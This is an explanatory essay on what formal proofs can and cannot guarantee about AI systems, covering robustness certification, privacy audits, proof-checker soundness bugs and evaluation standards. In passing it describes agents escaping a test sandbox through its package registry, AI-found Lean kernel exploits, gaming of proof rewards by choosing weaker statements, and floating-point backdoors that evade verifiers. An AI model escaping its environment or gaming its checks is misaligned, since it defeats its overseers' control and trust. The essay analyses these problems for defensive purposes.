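Suppose an AI agent can spend money only through a small program. The program starts with a balance of £100, refuses any purchase that costs more than the balance, and subtracts the price of every purchase it accepts. The specification is that total spending never exceeds £100. The invariant is that the balance is not negative and that balance and spending add up to £100. The invariant is true at the start. A refused purchase changes nothing. An accepted purchase lowers the balance and raises spending by the same amount, and it cannot take the balance below zero. Spending therefore never exceeds £100, however many purchases the agent makes. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its purchases, so it also covers an agent that is trying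 to overspend.

A particular program can be proved safe, as with the spending program, even if the general question of whether programs are safe is undecidable, which means that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that whether a program will ever stop is undecidable, and Kang and Kim show that, under mild conditions, whether a program is safe is undecidable too. A search for a proof may therefore fail even when the program is safe, and there is no rule for when to give up.

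Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing a system so that its safety is proved before deployment. Engineers have done this for some conventional software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. Training a neural network is very different, because nobody chooses the weights with a proof in mind.

### Proofs about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked through a small example in unusual detail. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from different random starting points. Each had only one layer. It read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The theorems have the form

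average score over all inputs ≥ b

where b is the number that the proof guarantees. Gross and colleagues scored right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, so the average is the model's accuracy, but the same form works for any score with an exact formula.

The model has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them, which gives its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues used inputs of four numbers because that was the longest input they could check this way.

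The search for shorter proofs used mechanistic interpretability, which works out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. These transformers give more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are 39, the largest gets about 53% of the attention. If the other three are 37, it gets about 93%.

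One shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because attention takes a weighted average, so a model that is right on all the simplified versions of an input is also right on the input itself. A still shorter proof groups the numbers well below the largest and assumes that every number in a group does as much harm as the worst one. The results are averages over the 151 models.

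| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Group the smaller numbers as well | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

All three guarantees hold for the same models. The shortest proof cannot rule out failures on 29.8% of inputs, but it does not show that the models fail on them.

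Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the explanation behind the proof fitted the model more closely. The researchers suggest that the strength of a guarantee could serve as a metric for how faithful an explanation is. Their evidence is a correlation among very similar small models, and the correlation may not hold for other models.

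### Why small errors add up

Short proofs lose strength because they must assume the worst about anything they leave unexplained. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The two always cancel, but a proof that examines them separately must allow for one adding 0 while the other subtracts 10. Gross and colleagues reduced such losses by combining the shared component of two parts before bounding what was left. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

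The trick works only if someone knows what the parts have in common, and unexplained errors often have no visible pattern. If 100 parts each contribute an error of 1 in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100, in case none of them cancel. This gap can be much larger in a deep network. If the best available proof shows only that each layer at most doubles an error, then after 30 layers it has to allow for an error about a billion times the original, even if the real error hardly grows.

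Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single layer. A model's attention depends on a product of several matrices, which are tables of numbers calculated from the weights. In the product, one pattern, which reflects the size of each input number, was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Replacing the product with that pattern caused little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, some large networks may behave well even though there is no short proof that they do.

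### Circuits with guarantees

Two papers from 2026 prove guarantees about more realistic networks, but these guarantees differ from the accuracy theorems of 2024. Both papers concern circuits, sets of components that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually check a circuit by running it on sample inputs without the rest of the network and comparing the results with the full network's.

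In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead required the circuit to match the network on every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of a picture. They joined the circuit and the full network into one network that takes a single input and gives both outputs. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs about networks, then checked that the two outputs could not differ by more than a set tolerance on any input in that region.

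On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that researchers would have accepted from samples passed this stricter check, so matching the network on samples was a poor guide to matching it on nearby inputs. When the search used the verifier, every circuit passed, because the method removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining ones still match the network. These circuits were slightly larger and took far longer to find. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, a circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. Because the method depends on verifiers, Hadad and colleagues could use it only on small image networks.

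A circuit can also change when researchers look for it with slightly different examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, addressed this by running a discovery method 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the example set. In the image experiments, they deleted each example with a probability p of 0.6 and kept a component only if they could be confident that the method would select it more than 95% of the time. Call this threshold τ. Their theorem guarantees that the kept components stay the same after up to r changes to the example set, where

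r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With these settings the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one example. It holds with 99.9% confidence because it depends partly on random sampling.

This method works on larger networks, including GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the certified circuits recognised their class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and were about half the size. Anani and colleagues measured these improvements, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. The theorem also doesn't establish that a circuit is the right explanation, because a discovery method that always selected the same useless components would be perfectly stable.

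### Robustness certificates

Most proofs about neural networks concern robustness. A classifier is robust at an input if no change below a stated size alters its answer. Its robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which it is both correct and robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower bound on this share, since it counts only correct answers that come with a proof of robustness. Attacks, which search for a small change that alters the answer, give an upper bound, because every successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust at that input.

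Verifiers calculate the range of values that each part of a network can produce. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1. Since ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least 0, the output can't exceed 1. This bound is correct but weak, because it comes from bounding the two units separately. A verifier can improve it by considering two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the output is x, and if x is larger, the output is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so the output never exceeds 0.5. A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, and no known method handles every network quickly.

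Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give recent figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. The best verifier in the competition had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures. The size of the change is the most any colour value may move, on a scale from 0 to 255. The top of the range in the last column is what the robust accuracy would be if every undecided picture turned out to be robust.

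| Pictures and network | Largest change | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |

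Each proof covers an enormous number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by up to 2 gives about 10²¹⁴⁷ different digital pictures.

Certified accuracy can be misleading when used to compare networks. The wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy against changes of up to 2 is almost 6 points below the standard network's. However, the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for the wide network, and the two networks' ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap. The wide network could therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

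Results from attacks can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating robustness. According to Brau and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 network by this standard classifies 74% of pictures correctly under attack. That is about twice the certified accuracy in the table for changes of up to 8, the usual limit in such tests. The two figures come from different networks, so together they do not give a lower and upper bound on the robust accuracy of either one. The 74% could fall if someone invents a better attack, as has often happened with earlier defences, but a better attack would not weaken a sound proof.

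The largest network in the competition's benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (its weights and similar trained numbers). Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the questions about this network allow only a single pixel to change. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Under the competition's rules, a tool that reports a failure must supply an input that causes it, but a tool can report robustness without supplying a proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs of robustness too.

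Another approach is to build the network so that a proof is easy. A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Suppose a classifier chooses the class with the highest score. Its answer can't change as long as the input moves by less than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. With L = 1 and scores of 3 and 2.5, the guaranteed distance is about 0.35, and calculating it takes a single run of the network.

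The gap between the scores is evidence of robustness only if L is known. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 brought it to the edge of a different answer. A network built with L = 1 was guaranteed to keep its answer under any change smaller than about 0.24.

*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters. It reports the best certified accuracy in nearly all its comparisons. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 108/255, however, an earlier network with 136 million parameters has a higher certified accuracy, 49.0%. That distance is enough to change all 3,072 colour values in an image by about 2 steps each.

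Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates for changes as large as these. Standard attention multiplies parts of its input by each other, so its sensitivity has no upper limit, much as the slope of x² keeps growing with x. Robustness is also a narrow property, since a classifier can be robust and still wrong. In text, even adding one word, such as "not", may change the correct answer.

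### A proof that refutes a metric

Proofs can also show that a metric does not indicate what its users think it does. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, which is its error on the training data. Sharpness measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. In 2017 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training on large batches of data tended to give sharper networks that generalised worse, meaning that they did worse on new data. This supported an older idea that less sharp networks generalise better.

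In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Laurent Dinh and colleagues proved that common measures of sharpness can change greatly while the network's outputs stay the same. Take a network with two weights, a and b, that computes b × ReLU(a × x). The weights a = 1 and b = 1 give the same output for every x as a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the two versions generalise equally well. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 1, so that both versions start with no error. Raising b by 0.01 changes the output to 1.01 in the original version and 1.1 in the rescaled one. The squared error is then 0.0001 in the original and a hundred times as large, 0.01, in the rescaled version.

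This refutes the claim that a network must have low sharpness, under those definitions, to generalise well. Low sharpness could still correlate with good generalisation, because ordinary training may rarely produce such rescaled weights. In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks and found that measures based on sharpness were among the best predictors of generalisation.

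Jungmin Kwon and colleagues repaired the definition in 2021 by proposing adaptive sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, raising b by 1% gives an output of 1.01 in both versions, so rescaling no longer affects the measurement. But fixing this mathematical flaw did not make the metric valid. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation in more modern settings, including transformers. It correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In several cases, sharper networks did better on unfamiliar kinds of data.

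Training methods that penalise sharpness often improve generalisation, but this does not prove that lower sharpness is the reason. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for some small networks, some of the least sharp solutions generalise badly, yet these methods still find solutions that generalise well.

Anyone proposing a metric based on weights can apply the same check by rescaling the weights without changing any output. If the metric changes, it can't depend only on the network's behaviour. The invented pathology score would pass if it is calculated only from the model's answers and their probabilities, though passing would not make it valid.

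### Estimates from the weights

Worst-case proofs become weak because they assume that unexplained errors combine as badly as possible. Gross and colleagues suggested assuming typical behaviour instead. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, has since developed a method of this kind. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights without running it on any inputs. The result is an estimate that depends on the assumption of typical behaviour, rather than a proof about the particular network or a statistical sample.

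The average output of a single ReLU unit can be calculated exactly when its input follows a normal distribution. If the input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, Wu and colleagues start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, tracking the averages, how the units vary together, and increasingly fine departures from a normal distribution. Tracking finer departures takes more computation but generally makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks.

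Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with random weights. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε², where n is the number of units in each layer. They proved that their best method takes time proportional to only n/ε² if n is large, the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough. The proof covers units whose outputs are polynomial functions of their inputs. ReLU is not polynomial, so they tested ReLU networks by experiment.

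In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one experiment, it estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. If none of 5,695 samples exceeded the threshold, that would only put the probability below about 1 in 1,900 with 95% confidence. However, the sampling bound comes with a guarantee that the estimate from the weights lacks, because the theorem only limits the average error across random networks. The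 error for one particular network could be much larger.

Wu and colleagues also make a much broader conjecture, which they call "bold" and have not proved. They propose that whenever someone can estimate a quantity by sampling or any other procedure, a method that reasons from the network's workings can do at least as well, though it may need information about how training selected the weights. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play.

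The main obstacle to using the method on real systems is that training adds structure to the weights, which the calculations for random networks ignore. In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the weights become more structured during training. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the questions that customers ask a chatbot.

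## What a proof takes for granted

Suppose the developer of the pathology score could overcome these obstacles and prove any true theorem about its score. It still could not validate the score by proof alone, for the following reasons:

1. A formal proof establishes a statement about objects that have exact mathematical definitions.
2. A theorem about a metric therefore links the metric to a formally defined quantity, such as the fall in an answer's probability when someone deletes the reasoning.
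3. A valid metric has to support a claim about the property that people care about, such as whether the written reasoning helped to produce the answer.
4. Whether the formal quantity matches that property depends on what people mean by the property and on how real systems behave. Axioms and definitions cannot settle either.

So the developer needs a conceptual argument and observations as well as a proof. Someone might resist the fourth premise by defining the property formally too and proving that the two definitions agree, but the same question then arises for the new definition. The developer could also define "idle reasoning" as reasoning whose deletion doesn't change the answer's probability. That would remove the gap, but the developer still wouldn't know whether a monitor can rely on the text.

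For the efficiency score, the gap between the quantity in the proof and the property itself is small. Suppose a program stops a model after 2,000 tokens on each question, and the model gets at least 80% of N questions right. It then gives at least 0.8N correct answers using at most 2,000N tokens, so its efficiency is at least 1,000 × 0.8N / 2,000N = 0.4 correct answers per 1,000 tokens. The gap arises because "right" here means "matches the answer key". If up to 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, at least 75% of the model's answers are actually correct, and the bound falls to 0.375.

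For the pathology score, the gap is large. A theorem might show that whenever the score is below 0.1, deleting the reasoning at least halves the probability of the answer. This could be true of a model that doesn't use its reasoning but is confused when the text is missing, or of a model whose reasoning is encoded and therefore useless to a monitor. More theorems about the same probabilities would not distinguish these cases from healthy reasoning, so the developer would still need experiments.

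### Four conditions for a safety proof

Kang and Kim identify four conditions that must hold for an accepted proof to guarantee that a deployed system is safe, and the proof establishes none of them.

| Condition | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The checker is sound, so it accepts only real proofs. | The accepted "proof" may not be a proof. |
| The theory is consistent, so its axioms never lead to a contradiction. | A false statement may have a correct proof. |
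| The definitions are adequate. | The theorem may be true but not mean what people mean by safety. |
| The mathematical model is faithful to the deployed system. | The model may be safe while the system is not. |

Consistency is probably the least worrying of these assumptions. Suppose a theory that includes basic arithmetic proves that a program never breaks its specification, but the program breaks it on some input after 500 steps. The theory can also reproduce those steps and prove that the violation happens, so it is inconsistent. Therefore, if a consistent theory proves that something never happens, the claim is true. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so people have to accept it on other grounds. But many proofs rely on the same theory, and logicians have had a century to look for contradictions.

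Inadequate definitions are a more common problem. The spending program described earlier provably limits an agent's purchases to £100. If the agent accepts a free trial that later becomes a £30 monthly subscription, the program counts the price as zero. The theorem is still true, but the owner is billed for the subscription. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a tool that correctly proves a weaker inequality than the mathematician wanted.

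*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. If so, nobody can prove that a system is harmless in every sense. Proofs of narrower claims can still be useful. For example, proving that a system stays within a spending limit doesn't require a definition of harm.

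### Bugs in a proof checker

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs, and its kernel is the core program that checks them. Anyone who could get the kernel to accept a contradiction could get it to accept any theorem. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed several bugs that made this possible.

The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

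Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) fixed a bug that people could exploit even when using comparator. Ramana Kumar had published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. The security project Openwall (2026) reports that both the kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof. According to the developers' explanation, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited two unrelated bugs: the kernel failed to check one step, and an older version of nanoda wrongly accepted the same step.

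In August, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed three more ways to prove a contradiction. Nanoda had accepted one of these bogus proofs too. Another exploited a 32-bit counter that could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory, so even correct logical rules would not have prevented it. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credits all three reports to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. It notes that each attack needs deliberately constructed input, so people who check only their own ordinary proofs face little risk.

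A fault can also lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a bug in a function that extracts parts of a text.

These bugs matter most when the author of a proof has a reason to cheat. If developers reward an AI system for every proof the kernel accepts, acceptance becomes a surrogate for proof, and finding a bug may be easier than proving the theorem. A second checker protects well against honest mistakes, which will rarely trigger bugs in both checkers, but less well against an author who knows of a bug in each. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects AI systems to keep finding such exploits. Developers can use the same systems to find the bugs first, as OpenAI's reports show.

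### When the model differs from the system

Kang and Kim illustrate an unfaithful model with the isolated environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. The testers had treated its package registry only as a channel for fetching software, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the testers' description would have been correct but would not have prevented the escape.

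Verifiers for neural networks have a similar problem with arithmetic. Their proofs usually concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 in the common 32-bit floating-point format, which can't represent 16,777,217, but equals 1 in the 64-bit format. The order matters too, since subtracting before adding gives 1 in both formats. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find false guarantees from two verifiers.

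Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited these differences. They hid small sums like the one above in a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that the result would switch the network between normal and harmful behaviour. One version was right on 98.11% of test pictures in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed both a network whose behaviour depended on precision and the hardest of three whose behaviour depended on the order of addition. The hardest network behaved normally in all the real settings they tried, so it shows a gap in the verifiers' guarantees but not a practical attack. Szász and colleagues note that a verifier can avoid the problem if the deployed computer always uses the same known precision, rounding and order.

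Even a verifier that has been proved correct can give false assurance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified program that issues robustness certificates for pictures. The program calculates exactly, but its guarantee holds only if the network does too. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes to a picture of about two millionths or less. At the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, a search of the test pictures found none.

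Murray then acted as a supplier trying to fool the certifier. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the handwritten-digit network and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two steps almost entirely cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can erase the small differences that determine the answer.

The altered network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of those (0.25%), Murray found a change within the certified size that altered the network's answer. The share was 2.5% and 7.9% in two other networks. Murray's own certifier adds an allowance for rounding and rejects all of these false certificates. A computer has checked the proofs of the certifier's method, but the program that runs it is a separate Python version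 with no proof.

### Differential privacy

With differential privacy, auditors can test a proved number directly. It limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a calculation, such as a statistic or a trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's data. In the definition given by Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible results,

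P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

Here exp(ε) limits how much one person's data can multiply the probability of a result, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The δ term is a small extra allowance. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, a result that has a 10% probability without a patient's record has at most an 11.1% probability with it.

A hospital that wants to publish the number of patients with a disease illustrates how the proof works. Adding or removing one patient's record changes this count by at most 1, a maximum called the sensitivity. The hospital adds random noise to the count, choosing an error of size t with a probability density proportional to exp(−εt). Adding or removing a record then changes the error needed to produce any particular published figure by at most 1, so it changes the probability density of that figure by a factor of at most exp(ε).

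To train a neural network this way, developers limit how much each example can affect each weight update and add noise in proportion to that limit. They then calculate the total ε over all the updates.

The proof gives an upper bound on ε. An auditor can get a lower bound by playing an attacker who tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The true positive rate is the share of models trained with the record that the attacker correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of models trained without it that the attacker wrongly flags. Since the definition limits how far apart these rates can be,

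ε ≥ ln[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate]

If this lower bound exceeds the proved upper bound, the guarantee is false. A failed attack doesn't confirm the guarantee, because another attack might succeed.

### An audit that contradicted a proof

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, a training method whose published code came with a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. The method trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues took one extra picture, gave it the wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 pictures and another 100,000 on the same pictures plus this one. They then flagged every model whose error on the extra picture was below a threshold they had chosen using separate models.

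The attack flagged 4,922 models that had seen the picture and 174 that had not. At a false positive rate of 0.174%, the guarantee allowed a true positive rate of only about 0.22%, but the attack achieved 4.922%. These rates suggest an ε of about 3.3. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, with less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of error. They estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed ε of 0.21 with 99% confidence.

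The cause was a mistake in the code. The code averaged the errors over a batch of 4,096 pictures before applying its limit, so each picture's contribution had already been divided by 4,096. It then divided the limit by 4,096 as well when it calculated the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The theorem described an algorithm that the code did not run. The method's developers accepted the finding and began adding more noise, which made the trained models considerably less accurate.

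Such mistakes are common. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, reusing the noisy results from the first run in the second. Any later step that should depend only on those results should then behave identically, so a difference reveals a leak. The tool also compares the sensitivity declared in the code with the change it observes. It can detect and locate a violation, but only if the chosen datasets trigger it.

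### Privacy guarantees for language models

*VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate, but the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. If a passage about someone appears in seven sequences, the standard bound for all seven together uses an ε of 14, which gives a probability factor of exp(14), or about 1.2 million. The real leak may be far smaller, but the theorem rules out very little in that case. Here again, the formal quantity, privacy per sequence, differs from the property people care about, privacy per person.

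The team also tested the model on about a million passages from its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether the model reproduced the next 50, exactly or nearly. It never did, while all the Gemma models without differential privacy sometimes did. This test could detect copying but not subtler leaks. Privacy also reduced performance. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

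Nobody can train a large language model 200,000 times to audit it, but *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reviews methods that need only one training run. The auditor creates many artificial records, called canaries, and randomly includes each one in the training data or leaves it out. An attacker then guesses which ones were included. If ε is 0.21 and δ is 0, even the best attacker can expect to guess at most 55% correctly, so 650 correct guesses out of 1,000 would refute the guarantee.

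These audits take less compute but can miss violations. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) cites evidence that, for some algorithms, the lower bound stays below the true ε however much data the auditor collects. The results also depend on the choice of canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses a language model to write them, with settings that make unusual text more likely. It also suggests inserting a canary several times to test the privacy of secrets shared by a small group, which is relevant to VaultGemma's repeated documents.

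### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want proofs that cover what AI systems do in the world. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a framework called guaranteed safe AI. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

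Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal methods on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land. Dickson also argued that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, someone would have to simulate years of a human body's life, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Even a perfect model would need data on the body's starting state that nobody can collect.

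Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the difficulty into the world model, because its supporters must still convince everyone that the model matches reality, and would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. The talk does support formal verification as one method among several.

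Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Physics and engineering already supply accurate models of many materials and devices. Omohundro also described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from specified kinds of attack, for example by proving that hardware doesn't leak cryptographic keys. Others have defended the DNA proposal similarly, arguing that checking an order against known pathogens is much easier than predicting what any possible sequence would do to a human body.

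The narrower proposals are much more plausible but promise less. A proof that a synthesiser never makes any sequence on a list does not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from it. Similarly, an engineer can prove that a program resists certain attacks, but proving that it never harms any other system would require a description of all those systems and their undiscovered bugs.

Moving the difficulty into the world model can still be worthwhile, because engineers can test a model, reuse it and make it err on the side of caution. But the proof can't reduce the risk that comes from errors in the model. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model of the synthesiser omits something important, and that such an omission would lead to a failure one time in ten. The chance of failure is then at least 0.2%, even if the proof rules out every failure within the model.

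### Cheaper proofs

Dickson doubted that AI would help much with building the models before it was too late. Since then, AI has made the proofs themselves much easier to write. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs, and Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the proofs for the new certifier. This strengthens Omohundro's case as it applies to ordinary software. A developer could now more easily produce proofs for the program that limits an agent's spending, or for parts of the environment that isolates an agent during tests.

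Someone still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one. Murray personally audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, because a checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem means what its author intended. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof could make its task easier by choosing a weaker statement, so these audits become more important as proofs take less work to produce.

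Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a world model accurate either, and it may not help with large trained networks if no short proof of their good behaviour exists. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written, formally verified software, but doubts that it can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, developers would keep using trained networks for those tasks and would need other ways to manage the risks.

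## What evaluation standards ask developers to show

Developers can't prove most safety claims about trained networks, so official rules and guidance mainly call for careful tests and a written justification for relying on the results. Most of these documents are recent, and many are voluntary or still in draft.

### The EU's code of practice

Some of the most detailed requirements are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published on 10 July 2025. The chapter is for companies that provide the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's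 first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

Companies that sign the code must conduct their main model evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts.

| Requirement | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of flaws in method. | Large samples, control of confounders, repeated runs under different conditions |
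| External validity | The results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. | A record of how the test differs from real use, varied test environments |
| Reproducibility | Other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. | Independent replication, secure release of data and code to the AI Office |

All three were among four criteria that Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed when no standards existed for the quality of these evaluations.

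The three properties do not include construct validity, which is whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. A pathology score could give the same result in every run, in varied environments and when other people run it, yet still respond to the length of the reasoning instead of its role. Controlling for length would expose this. The chapter lists controlling for confounders as one way to show internal validity, but a developer may choose other ways.

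Another of the chapter's examples is using reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'". A developer who relies on written reasoning in this way must first show that it represents those workings, which the pathology score is supposed to measure.

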